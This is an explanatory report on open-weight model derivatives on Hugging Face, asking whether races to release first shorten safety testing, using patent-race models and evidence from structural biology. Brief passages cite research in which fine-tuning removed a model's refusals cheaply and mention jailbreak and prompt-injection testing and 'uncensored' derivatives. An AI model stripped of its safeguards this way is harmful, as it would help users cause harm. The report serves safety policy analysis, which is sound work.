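# Priority races among open-weight model derivatives and the safety testing done before release

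## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the question of safety testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and a typical language model has billions of them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers publish weights for anyone to download, and Fortune (2026) describes open-weight models as building blocks for new AI products.

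Many people who take a copy of an open-weight model modify it and publish the result. The model they started from is the base model, the modified version is a derivative, and the person or organisation that publishes the derivative is a releaser. Most derivatives appear on hubs, which are public sites that host models for download. The largest by far is Hugging Face, which reported 13 million users for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

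When a popular base model comes out, people may hurry to release the first modified version of it. One worry is that in their hurry they will do less safety testing, which checks before release whether a model complies with harmful requests or behaves dangerously in other ways. Another is that they will release versions without safeguards, meaning a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

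### How a base model gives rise to derivatives

There are four common ways to make a derivative. To make a fine-tune, the releaser continues training the base model on new examples, such as medical questions or role-play dialogue, which changes the weights throughout. An adapter is cheaper to make, because the releaser leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on that users load with them. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one. Quantisation produces a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

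Some derivatives take much more effort to make than others. A fine-tune needs data and a training run, and two fine-tunes on different data are different products. Compression needs neither, so many people can make nearly the same compressed copy on the day a base model appears. If releasers race at all, they seem most likely to race to release compressed copies.

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) catalogued all 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025 and found 540,838 whose releasers had declared a base model. Fine-tunes and adapters together made up 79.0% of these, compressed copies 18.6% and merges 2.4%. The true number of derivatives is higher. Chen and colleagues checked 378 widely downloaded text models by hand and found that about a third of the derivatives among them named no base model.

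Derivatives also have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, draw these lineages as family trees. One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as compressed copies. All the others descend from just two of those fine-tunes. The longest chain that Chen and colleagues traced has 40 steps. Even a compressed copy of a merge of two fine-tunes is three steps removed from the base model that the original developer tested.

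### What a visitor to the hub sees

Hugging Face's main list, *Models*, shows each model's releaser, download count and likes, which are one-click endorsements by users. Visitors can sort the list by a trending score that Hugging Face calculates. The site also records when each releaser created the model's page, so anyone can reconstruct the order in which rival derivatives appeared.

A compressed copy of a model can have more downloads than the original but fewer likes. On 28 October 2026 the trending list included Flint, a language model with about 14,000 downloads and 1,110 likes. A compressed copy of Flint from Unsloth, a redistributor (a releaser who repackages other people's models into formats that are easier to run), had 178,000 downloads and 303 likes. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 117,000 downloads, while one research group's compressed copy had 1.38 million downloads and about an eighth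 of the original's likes. The same list included several derivatives with "uncensored" in their names.

Redistributors of this sort are no longer marginal. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a new layer between the makers of base models and their users. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for home computers, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account.

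Download counts can overstate how much a model is used. Longpre and colleagues found that software repeatedly and automatically downloads certain old models that nobody is really using. They therefore counted one download per user per day and, for many of their comparisons, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The public counter has no such filter, so a large number on a model's page may partly reflect automated downloads.

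A visitor also sees the model card, a page on which the releaser describes the model, its intended uses and its risks, and where one would expect to read about safety testing. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words, and cards tend to get shorter and more formulaic from base model to derivative. In the hand-checked sample from Chen and colleagues, 83% of models lacked any performance figures. When an entry is missing, the user cannot tell whether anyone ran a test.

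### Size and shape of the hub

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. It had 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million seven months later, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on Hugging Face's summer report. According to the same article, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. An unsafe derivative picked at random would probably reach almost nobody, so the main concern is the few that become popular.

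Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. By autumn, Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story from 凤凰网 on Hugging Face's next survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026).

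Alibaba told Fortune in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the hub's figure for the same summer. Undeclared derivatives could explain part of the gap. If a third of Qwen's derivatives don't have a declared base model, including them would raise the hub's count from 151,000 to roughly 220,000. The rest of the gap may come from copies hosted elsewhere or from a looser definition of a derivative. Counts of derivatives are therefore accurate to within a factor of two at best.

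Families of this size are rare. Chen and colleagues sorted the declared relationships into 25,184 families, each descending from one base model. Of these, 80% had five members or fewer, and only 117 had more than a thousand. This limits where a race could matter, because developers have little to gain from being first when a base model has only three derivatives.

Large families also grow unevenly. The ten largest that Laufer and colleagues plotted follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. During seventeen weeks in 2025, the family of the image generator FLUX.1-dev gained about 10,000 members, while the hub's largest family at the time, that of an older small Qwen model, gained 25. Crowding is the number of rival derivatives of the same base model released at about the same time. It therefore varies between families and over time, and an average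 over the whole hub would hide this variation.

### What it would mean to test a derivative

The simplest safety test is a list of requests that a safeguarded model should refuse. The tester sends each one to the derivative, counts how often it complies, and does the same with the base model to see what the modification changed. Chen and colleagues used 520 such cases to measure jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to produce something it should refuse. They used another 4,900 for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text the model processes. More demanding tests check for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These tests matter most when the releaser has trained the model on specialised material.

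Several parties could test a derivative for safety. The releaser has the derivative before anyone else and can hold it back. The hub could test at upload, although in spring 2025 it was receiving about 27,000 new models a week. The base model's developer knows the original best but may never hear of the derivative. Governments or independent institutes could test the most popular derivatives, and users can test for themselves.

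In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) weigh similar options for deciding who should have access to which models. They consider self-assessment by developers fast but unverified, and regulation authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body. The same trade-offs would apply to derivatives.

The usual objection to safety testing is its cost. Practitioners interviewed by Chen and colleagues said that benchmark testing for bias and security flaws is too expensive for most people who use these models, and that they have little immediate incentive to do it. There were only three interviewees, and the objection applies more to thorough testing than to basic testing. Running 520 prompts should be a modest job for somebody who has just fine-tuned the same model, but a redistributor who publishes dozens of compressed copies a week could spend longer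 testing them than making them.

Toh and Jain argue that a base model's test results do not hold for its derivatives. A model's refusals depend on the same weights that the developer of a derivative modifies, and a small amount of further training can undo them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200, and work by Qi and colleagues in which even harmless training data weakened a model's refusals.

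Chen and colleagues found less uniform results when they compared 75 popular derivatives made by further training with their base models. Among the 19 that had retrained all the weights, the change in jailbreak success ranged from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 36, with a median close to zero, and the success rate of prompt injection rose by 16 to 36 points. The 16 adapters mostly stayed close to their base models. Eight merges tended to be about as safe as either their safest or their least safe parent, and were seldom near the average. Compression to eight or four bits changed little in the four models they tried. For harsher compression, they report in the introduction that jailbreaks increased at two bits, but in the detailed results they describe a sudden drop in two very small models.

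So a base model's safety tests are a fair guide to an ordinary adapter but a poor guide to a full fine-tune or a merge. An adapter can still be unsafe, since Lermen and colleagues used an adapter method to remove the Llama model's safeguards. The adapters in the comparison probably left the safeguards alone because their makers were not trying to remove them.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off an abuser or install a fix. Toh and Jain point out that a developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Releasers and developers take about 6,190 models a week off the hub in the 2025 data, but this does not delete the copies on other people's machines. A releaser who discovers a problem a week after release can post a warning and a better version, and hope that people switch.

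### Three separate claims

Suppose two local reporters hear at the same council meeting that a school is going to close. Whoever publishes first gets the readers and the credit. Each would like to phone the head teacher to confirm the date, but that might take an hour, and the other could publish first. Both would make the call if each knew that the other would wait, but neither knows this, so both publish without checking.

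A priority race is a contest in which the first to disclose a result gets more credit or profit than those who follow. Economists have modeled such races formally, mostly with patents in mind. A race between developers of open-weight derivatives shortens safety testing only if they have equivalent models to release, releasing first brings an advantage, testing takes long enough to lose the lead, and each developer would have tested without a rival. Any of these conditions can fail on a model hub. The last one fails, for example, when a hobbyist would not have run refusal tests anyway.

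The worry about derivatives therefore contains three claims, and the evidence may support one without supporting the others.

1. Releasers race for priority. This requires that an early derivative earns more than an equally good late one, and that releasers hurry because of it. A burst of uploads just after a base model appears is weak evidence, since nobody could have started sooner.

2. The race shortens safety testing. Here the comparison has to be between what releasers test when they face many rivals and what the same releasers, or similar ones, test when they face few. Finding that most derivatives come with no reported tests would not settle it, because lack of money, skill or interest would produce the same result. No study found so far measures the effect of crowding on the testing of derivatives directly, so any answer has to lean on inference from other fields and from indirect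 signs on the hubs.

3. The race causes safeguards to be removed. Stripping out refusals on purpose is an extra step, and a releaser who only wanted to save time would skip it. People may make these versions simply because users want them, race or no race. A contest to publish the first uncensored version of a new model is still possible, and so is an accident, in which a hurried fine-tune weakens the safeguards and the releaser never checks.

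## How patent-race models lead rivals to disclose too early

Early models of patent races explain how much rivals spend and how quickly one of them makes a discovery. Later models describe how long a firm keeps working on a discovery before disclosing it. Any safety testing would happen during this delay, which is called maturation.

### Races in which only speed matters

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms in which the first to make a discovery takes the whole of a fixed prize. Each firm invests once, at the start, and a larger investment gives it a better chance of making the discovery in any given week. The race is memoryless, meaning that this chance does not depend on how long the firm has been searching.

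Each firm in this race invests more than would be best for society. If two firms are equally likely to win and one doubles its weekly chance of discovery, its probability of winning rises from a half to two thirds. The discovery also tends to come sooner, which is good for everyone, but part of the firm's gain is prize money the other firm would otherwise have won. Firms deciding whether to enter the race make the same calculation, so too many join.

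In Loury's model, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the first discovery still comes earlier because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation with the same title, changed one assumption so that firms pay for research week by week until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more per week when it has more rivals, because the race is shorter and it expects to pay for fewer weeks. Lee and Wilde list which of Loury's conclusions depend on how costs work, and the list does not include overinvestment or excess entry.

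In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that competition can make research too fast and that firms may take too few risks. Earlier authors had firms choose a single level of spending for the race, but Jennifer Reinganum let them vary it during the race.

In all these models, the prize does not depend on how carefully the winner worked. A firm cannot win with a half-finished invention, or earn more by waiting and improving it. Applied to open-weight models, the theory predicts duplicated work and early uploads. It makes no prediction about skipped safety tests because it does not include quality.

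Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even the prediction that firms will compete hard depends on the race being memoryless. In one of their models, experience improves a firm's chances, and the research is profitable for one firm but not for two. A follower that cannot overtake the leader drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start. Competition returns when a follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by getting lucky at an early stage. Similarly, if everyone on a model hub expects one redistributor to publish the first compressed copy of each new model, others may not bother, and there would be less racing than the number of capable releasers suggests.

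### The decision to stop improving and disclose

*Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a race in which firms have a reason to delay patenting. Each of N + 1 firms pays a running cost c while the race lasts. Each makes its breakthrough at a random time, at an average rate λ, and keeps it secret. It can then patent the invention immediately or improve it first, quickly at first and then more slowly. The race ends when any firm files a patent. A firm that files at time t after its breakthrough receives W(t), and each of its rivals receives L(t), which may be zero.

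Consider a firm that has already spent time T improving its invention and could wait a short moment longer. If W'(T) is the speed at which the winner's payoff is growing, waiting gains the firm W'(T) per unit of time. Against this it pays the running cost c. It also receives its payoff later, which costs rW(T) at interest rate r. Finally, a rival may file first, which happens at rate Nλ and costs the firm the difference between winning and losing. The firm should file when the gain from waiting only just covers these costs:

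rW(T) = W'(T) − c − Nλ[W(T) − L(T)]

Hopenhayn and Squintani derive this stopping condition from V(t), the value of still being in the race. While a firm waits, V satisfies rV = V' − c + Nλ(L − V). When the firm is indifferent between waiting and filing, V equals W and V' equals W'. Substituting W and W' into the equation gives the condition above.

Every rival files a fixed time after its own breakthrough, so filings arrive at the same rate as breakthroughs and the risk of losing is Nλ. This makes promises to wait hard to keep. If all the firms agreed to wait an extra month, filings would start a month later but then arrive as often as before. A firm deciding whether to wait one more day would then face the same daily risk and be just as tempted to file early.

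If an invention is valuable at the moment of breakthrough and improves only slowly, even a short wait loses more than it gains, so T is zero and the invention is worth patenting immediately. A compressed copy of a good model may well be like this, since it is useful as soon as it runs.

W counts only the benefits that reach the firm. If users cannot tell a tested derivative from an untested one and reward both equally, safety testing adds nothing to W. A releaser who cares only about that reward would then skip the tests even without rivals.

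### Why firms may file too early or too late

To judge whether T is too short, Hopenhayn and Squintani compare it with what the firms would do as a team that cared about consumers and about one another. Write S(t) for the total value to society of an invention patented at time t. The team stops when

rS(T) = S'(T) − (N + 1)c

The team pays every member's running costs, and it does not fear losing the race because it does not care which member files. Subtracting one condition from the other shows three differences between the team's choice and the individual firm's.

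While a firm perfects its invention, its N rivals keep paying for research that may come to nothing. The firm ignores these duplicated costs, so it tends to file too late.

Another factor is what Hopenhayn and Squintani call the real-option trade-off. A firm that has not yet filed can still improve its invention, and that option can be worth more or less to the firm than to society. They expect this difference to delay filing when an inventor cannot develop the applications itself, as when a small pharmaceutical company sells its discovery to a larger one. When a new product makes established ones obsolete, they expect firms to file too early, because even a slightly better product can then take competitors' customers.

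The last is fear of pre-emption, the term Nλ[W − L], which always pushes firms to file too early. Fear of pre-emption and duplicated costs both grow with the number of rivals. Leaving aside the real-option trade-off, their net effect is N(λ[W − L] − c), so firms file too early if λ[W − L] is larger than c. This is more likely when research is cheap and breakthroughs come quickly. Firms file too late when research is expensive and success is rare. Derivatives are cheap and quick to make compared with drugs, so the people releasing them are probably disclosing too early, if they are racing at all.

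Hopenhayn and Squintani also study a long series of races in which each invention builds on the one before. In this setting, more rivals clearly lead to earlier disclosure relative to what is best for society. Turnover has the opposite effect, because a firm that may drop out before the next race gains little from letting others build on its invention and so holds on to it for too long. Developers also build on model derivatives, and most releasers probably gain little from that later work. An early release therefore has some value to other developers, which has to be weighed against any testing the releaser skipped.

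When Hopenhayn and Squintani wrote, nobody had systematically measured how strong the fear of pre-emption is. They offer anecdotes, such as Alexander Graham Bell hurrying to file his telephone patent before he had finished the invention because he knew others were close. Elisha Gray filed papers for a rival telephone on the same day. Hopenhayn and Squintani also cite Magazzini and colleagues, who found that pharmaceutical and biotechnology patents tended to receive fewer citations where more firms were competing. This could be because firms in crowded fields rush, or because the inventions left to find there are smaller.

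### An estimate from seed breeding

Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the series-of-races model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s to estimate how large the losses might be. A new variety cost about $2.25 million and took 7.9 years of research on average, followed by 3.2 years of development. They treated the industry as four equal firms. A new variety began to gain value about six years into the research, so they set the average time to a breakthrough at six years. They could not observe how quickly value grew after that, so they chose the growth path that best reproduced the industry's actual research times and returns.

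In the fitted model, firms research a variety for 7.76 years before patenting it. The best research period for society would be 11.12 years, or 43% longer. Because they stop early, the firms produce only 62% of the welfare they could.

Weaker patents raise welfare, mainly by reducing the number of competitors. In the fitted model, the winner initially keeps 76% of an invention's social value. Cutting this share to 60% leaves all four firms in the race and raises welfare by only about 5%. At 34%, only two firms find it worth competing. Because they face less competition, they research for longer, and welfare is 46% higher than at 76%.

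The direction of this result depends heavily on the assumptions. Hopenhayn and Squintani had the same four firms compete in every race, so there was no turnover to cause late filing. In their model, competition without turnover always leads to early filing when patents are at full strength. The best-fitting growth path also had no diminishing returns, which makes extra years of research look more valuable. They report that their conclusions held when they changed the parameters, but the exercise is better read as a guess at the size of the problem than as a test of whether it exists. The 43% and 46% figures are for seeds and cannot be applied to AI models.

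### Whether stronger rights make firms hurry

One might expect a stronger patent, which gives the winner more of an invention's value, to make firms file sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that it can also make them wait. A stronger patent makes it worse to lose, but it also makes each further improvement worth more to the winner. If α is the strength of the patent, firms wait longer as α rises when

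∂W'/∂α > (r + Nλ) ∂W/∂α − Nλ ∂L/∂α

The left side of the inequality is how much a stronger patent adds to the gain from waiting, and the right side is how much it adds to the loss from waiting, through both delay and the risk of losing the race. When the right side is larger, a stronger patent makes firms file sooner. The article's sentence introducing this result reverses the direction, but the inequality and its proof agree.

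### When the prize is scientific credit

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) studied the same decision for researchers who compete for priority. Their setting is closer to a model hub, where nobody obtains a patent by publishing first. In a 2013 version, they assume that whoever publishes second gets nothing.

Charles Darwin wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection but worried about losing priority. In 1858 he learned from a parcel sent by Alfred Russel Wallace that Wallace had the same idea, and he decided to publish a short sketch instead. The Linnean Society heard both men's papers on the same day, so even in this famous race the loser received some credit.

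In the simplest version of the model, each researcher has breakthroughs at a constant rate λ. A researcher with one rival waits until the payoff's percentage growth rate has slowed to λ, and one with N rivals waits until it has slowed to Nλ. If the payoff is adjusted for the cost of delay, this is the same stopping condition as in the patent race when there is no running cost and the loser gets nothing.

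A single rival can lead a researcher to publish much sooner. In one example, Bobtcheff and colleagues set the annual discount rate at 10% and the growth rate of a project's payoff at 5%. A researcher working alone would wait 13.86 years before publishing. With one rival, and breakthroughs that take a year on average, the wait falls to 0.93 years, and the researcher's expected payoff at the outset falls to 9.1% of its value without a rival. They chose these numbers to show an order of magnitude and did not estimate them from data.

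In the model, researchers delay publishing only because they don't know whether a rival has had the same breakthrough. If two researchers knew they had made the same discovery at the same moment, each would try to publish just before the other, so neither would wait. Compressed copies of a new base model come close to this case, since everyone can start on the same day. A fine-tune on private data is more like a secret breakthrough, because rivals can't tell who is working on one or how far along it is.

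The pressure can also change over time. If breakthroughs become more frequent, later results are less mature, and the reverse holds if they become rarer. If interest in a base model is intense at first and then fades, releasers who start later would face fewer rivals and, other things being equal, would test more.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider a "hare" who has breakthroughs more often than a "tortoise". The hare always waits longer, because the tortoise is less of a threat. The tortoise has to hurry, and hurries more if the hare gets faster. By the same logic, a well-equipped redistributor would test more than the hobbyists competing with it. This pattern on a hub would be weak evidence of a race, however, since the redistributor probably also has more money for testing.

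Tools that speed up discovery lower the quality of published work because researchers have more to fear from one another, whereas tools that help them develop a discovery raise quality because waiting becomes more rewarding. So software that makes fine-tuning easier could worsen a race among releasers, while faster safety tests could offset some of the damage.

### An illustrative race between releasers

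This example uses made-up numbers to show how these forces combine. Suppose several people are preparing similar derivatives of a new base model, with no running costs (c = 0). Let Q be a derivative's quality as a fraction of the best it could be. Quality rises quickly and then levels off, following Q = 1 − exp(−kt), where t is the time since the releaser first had a working version. The winner's payoff, W, is proportional to Q. A later finisher earns a fraction s of the winner's payoff, called the loser's share, so L = sW.

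Putting these into the stopping condition gives Q' = hQ, where h = r + Nλ(1 − s). Here h is the rate at which waiting loses value, from impatience and from the risk of being beaten together. Since Q' is also equal to k(1 − Q), the solution is

Q = k/(k + h) and T = (1/k) ln(1 + k/h)

Suppose k = 0.5, λ = 0.1 per day and r = 0.01 per day, so each competitor needs ten days on average to get a working version. Suppose also that the winner takes everything, so s = 0.

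| Rivals (N) | Days of maturation (T) | Quality at release (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

Adding one rival cuts maturation time by more than half but lowers quality by only 16 points, because the last few days were adding little. Going from one rival to ten cuts another 2.6 days and lowers quality by a further 49 points. But users do get the first derivative sooner. If everyone starts when the base model appears, it arrives after 8.4 days on average with one rival and 1.7 days with ten.

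Rivals' speed matters as much as their number, because the formula depends only on the product of the two, Nλ. Ten rivals who each need ten days on average create the same pressure as one rival who needs a single day.

This example assumes that a derivative is worthless when it first works. A compressed copy would already have some value, so suppose it starts at 0.6 of its full value and gains the rest at the same rate through checking and fixing. With one rival, the releaser now waits 1.6 days. With three rivals the wait is about two hours, and with four or more the releaser publishes immediately.

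Safety tests also tend to be hard to split up. A releaser who runs half a list of harmful prompts learns something but may not have a result to report. Suppose a derivative is ready, ten rivals are at work as before, and the test has value only once it is complete. Waiting an hour for the test reduces the releaser's expected payoff by about 4%. Waiting a day reduces it by 64%, so a day-long test would have to multiply the derivative's value by about 2.7 to be worthwhile. A race this intense need not stop releasers from running a short refusal test if they care about the result at all, but it would rule out most slow and thorough evaluations.

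The time a releaser spends on maturation is also an unreliable guide to quality. If better tools double k in the original example with ten rivals, quality at release rises from 0.33 to 0.50 even though maturation time falls from 0.8 days to 0.7.

The example also assumes that work stops at release, but a releaser on a hub can upload a corrected version the next day. Hopenhayn and Squintani consider firms that keep improving an invention after patenting it. Where new inventions replace old ones, they need extra assumptions to preserve their results, such as that further improvement is expensive. Correcting a derivative is often cheap, which makes it more tempting to publish first and fix problems afterwards.

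In this example, making first place more valuable does not by itself shorten maturation. Doubling the prize doubles both the gain from another day of work and the loss from being beaten, so T stays the same. With a positive running cost, T would rise slightly, because the cost would be smaller relative to the prize. A more popular base model could still lead to less testing if it attracts more rivals. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, includes this kind of entry in a model of scientific competition and tests the model on structural biology.

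## Evidence from science that races lower quality

The best evidence on these models comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used the field's public archive to test whether competition leads scientists to publish worse work. These scientists, like those in *Researcher's Dilemma*, were competing for credit.

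### How important projects attract rivals

Hill and Stein model two scientists who have the same idea. Each first decides how much to invest in starting the project, for example by trying to grow a usable crystal of a protein. More investment raises the probability, g, that the project starts. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work on the project before publishing, which is its maturation time. Each extra unit of maturation time raises the project's quality, Q, by less and less.

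Projects also differ in potential, P, which is how important the scientific community expects the result to be. A finished project is worth P times Q. The first scientist to publish receives a larger share of this value than the second, who can still receive something. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started, and each believes the other could start at any time up to Δ before or after they do.

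If s is the loser's share and r the discount rate, Hill and Stein find that each scientist publishes when

Q'/Q = r + g(1 − s) / (Δ[2 − g(1 − s)])

The left side is the percentage rate at which quality is improving. The last term on the right represents the fear of pre-emption, as in the patent race's stopping condition. It grows when a rival is more likely to be working on the project, when the reward for second place is smaller, and when rivals tend to start close together. Without a rival, the term is zero, and the scientist waits until Q'/Q has fallen to r.

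A planner who did not care which scientist finished first would also wait until then, so in Hill and Stein's model a race always makes scientists publish too early. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms can also disclose too late, partly because of running costs that Hill and Stein leave out.

They prove three propositions:

1. When a rival is more likely to start the same project, scientists spend less time on it and its quality is lower.
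2. Scientists invest more in starting projects with high potential, so these projects have more competition.
3. Scientists therefore finish high-potential projects faster and do them less well.

The equation for when to publish does not include a project's potential. As in the example of the releasers, a bigger prize therefore makes people hurry only because it attracts rivals.

### Measuring quality separately from popularity

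The archive, the Protein Data Bank, held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period Hill and Stein studied. Most journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper about it. To find a structure, scientists usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. With more time, they can grow better crystals or refine the model further.

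Hill and Stein combined three measures of how well the scientists did the work into one index. The first is resolution, the level of detail in the X-ray data. The second is R-free, the mismatch between the protein model and a tenth of the data that the scientists set aside when fitting it. The third is the share of the protein's building blocks that are bent at implausible angles in the model. The data bank calculates or checks these figures itself.

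Citations would have been a poor measure of quality, because a careless structure of a protein that matters for drug development can attract more citations than a careful structure of an obscure one. Downloads are a poor measure of a derivative's safety for the same reason.

Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it. They based the predictions on facts known before anyone had solved the structure, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough guide to what scientists expected.

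They measured maturation as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the months or years that scientists spend growing crystals. They counted a structure as part of a race if two teams worked on nearly identical proteins and the losing team deposited its structure before the winning team's became public.

### Results for ordinary laboratories

Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, using 16,215 new structures from university and company laboratories. The high-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from roughly 6%. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

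Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. Careless scientists might also choose important proteins, so Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist. A gap of about half a standard deviation remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

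Proteins can be difficult for reasons other than size, so Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which were publicly funded to solve a wide range of proteins and make later work easier. These groups had less reason to care about priority, and only about a fifth of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with more than four fifths of other laboratories' structures. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too.

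| Change from low to high potential | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturation | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

Hill and Stein prefer the difference of 0.4 to the full gap of 0.7 as an estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative, because the structural-genomics groups published some of their work and may have felt pressure to be first. But the estimate could be too high. These groups worked on smaller, less studied proteins, and if they picked the easier ones among the important proteins, the quality of their work would have stayed high for reasons unrelated to racing.

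The structural-genomics groups were also faster, taking 0.6 years on average compared with 1.7 years for other laboratories, yet their structures were slightly better. They often did not write a paper, and their proteins tended to be simpler. A fast release is therefore weak evidence of careless work unless the people being compared do similar jobs.

### The link with actual races

A more direct test produced a weaker result. Hill and Stein compared structures that were part of a race and structures that were not, adjusting for size. Scientists in a race finished about five months faster, and their structures were only 0.02 standard deviations worse, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

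Hill and Stein argue that this comparison understates the effect because scientists react to the rivals they expect, so many hurry when they have no rival and some take their time because they don't know they have one. To avoid this problem, they used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than other proteins, probably because of their medical uses. That difference in competition corresponded to about two months less maturation and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality.

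Comparing human proteins with others works only if competition is the sole reason their quality differs. Hill and Stein found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex, which supports their argument but does not rule out every other difference. The evidence that races lower quality in this field is good, but it depends on indirect measures of rivalry.

### Checks that scientists would skip

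The closest parallel to skipped safety testing comes from a survey experiment by Hill and Stein, who wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete responses. They asked each respondent to imagine having preliminary results for a project. In this scenario, they randomly set the chance that another team was working on something very similar at either less than 10% or greater than 90%.

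Respondents then estimated how long they would take to submit a paper and said which of six checks they would carry out first:

- repeating the key experiments
- running additional supporting experiments
- reviewing the code
- reviewing the analysis
- proofreading the manuscript
- reviewing the literature

Hill and Stein gave one point for each "yes", half a point for "maybe" and none for "no".

Researchers with a likely rival expected to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Their average score for the checks was 3.4% lower. The difference was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. These are probably among the slowest checks on the list, and a race should put the most pressure on slow checks.

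A much higher chance of a rival therefore cut planned time by about a third but planned checks by only a few percent. Perhaps scientists save time mainly in other ways, such as working on fewer projects at once. They may also be reluctant to admit they would skip a check, even in an anonymous survey. About nine in ten of the people contacted did not complete the survey, and those who did described an imaginary project.

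In a separate question, Hill and Stein randomly varied the project's importance. Respondents who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected to publish in a medium-impact journal. This difference supports the second proposition without relying on predicted citations.

Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in nine other fields, from ecology to social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 people and received 8,237 responses in all. In every field, scientists planned to spend less time on their work when a rival was likely. They also planned less checking in ten of eleven groups, two of which were overlapping samples of structural biologists. Nine of the eleven results for checks were statistically significant.

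The few-percent fall may not carry over to derivatives. Colleagues and journals expect scientists to do many of these checks, but a releaser who sees safety testing as optional might drop it more readily.

### What it costs to repair hurried work

Lower quality at first publication matters less if somebody soon improves the result. Hill and Stein looked for later, better versions of each protein structure. They also estimated how good ordinary laboratories' structures would have been if those laboratories had behaved like structural-genomics groups. Using the best version of each structure instead of the original closed about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and that estimate.

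These repairs were expensive because scientists usually had to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on how they defined a repeat. At an assumed cost of $80,000 to $160,000 each, the total since 1971 is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The highest figure includes repeats that were no better than the original, so the lower end is easier to defend as a cost of racing. Even the lower figure assumes that, without races, scientists would not have needed to repeat the work.

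Improvements were also slow. The first came after 3.1 years on average, and the best version after 4.1 years. In the meantime, about 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories missed a suggested resolution threshold for designing drugs, and about 45% missed the R-free threshold. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs targeted proteins whose best available structure missed these thresholds.

Publishing early is less wasteful when others can add to the work without repeating it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had published half of it a year earlier, someone else could have added the remaining species without redoing the first half.

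Safety testing of an open-weight derivative is more like Sibley's survey, since anyone can test the published weights without retraining the model. But somebody has to want to do it, and a three-year delay would be far too long for a derivative that people use heavily in its first few weeks. If the derivative fails, fixing it may also require more training.

### How much the loser keeps

The worse it is to finish second, the more a race hurries people. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much worse it is using the same data bank. Because the data bank keeps each deposit secret until the paper comes out, or for a year if there is no paper, they could identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public.

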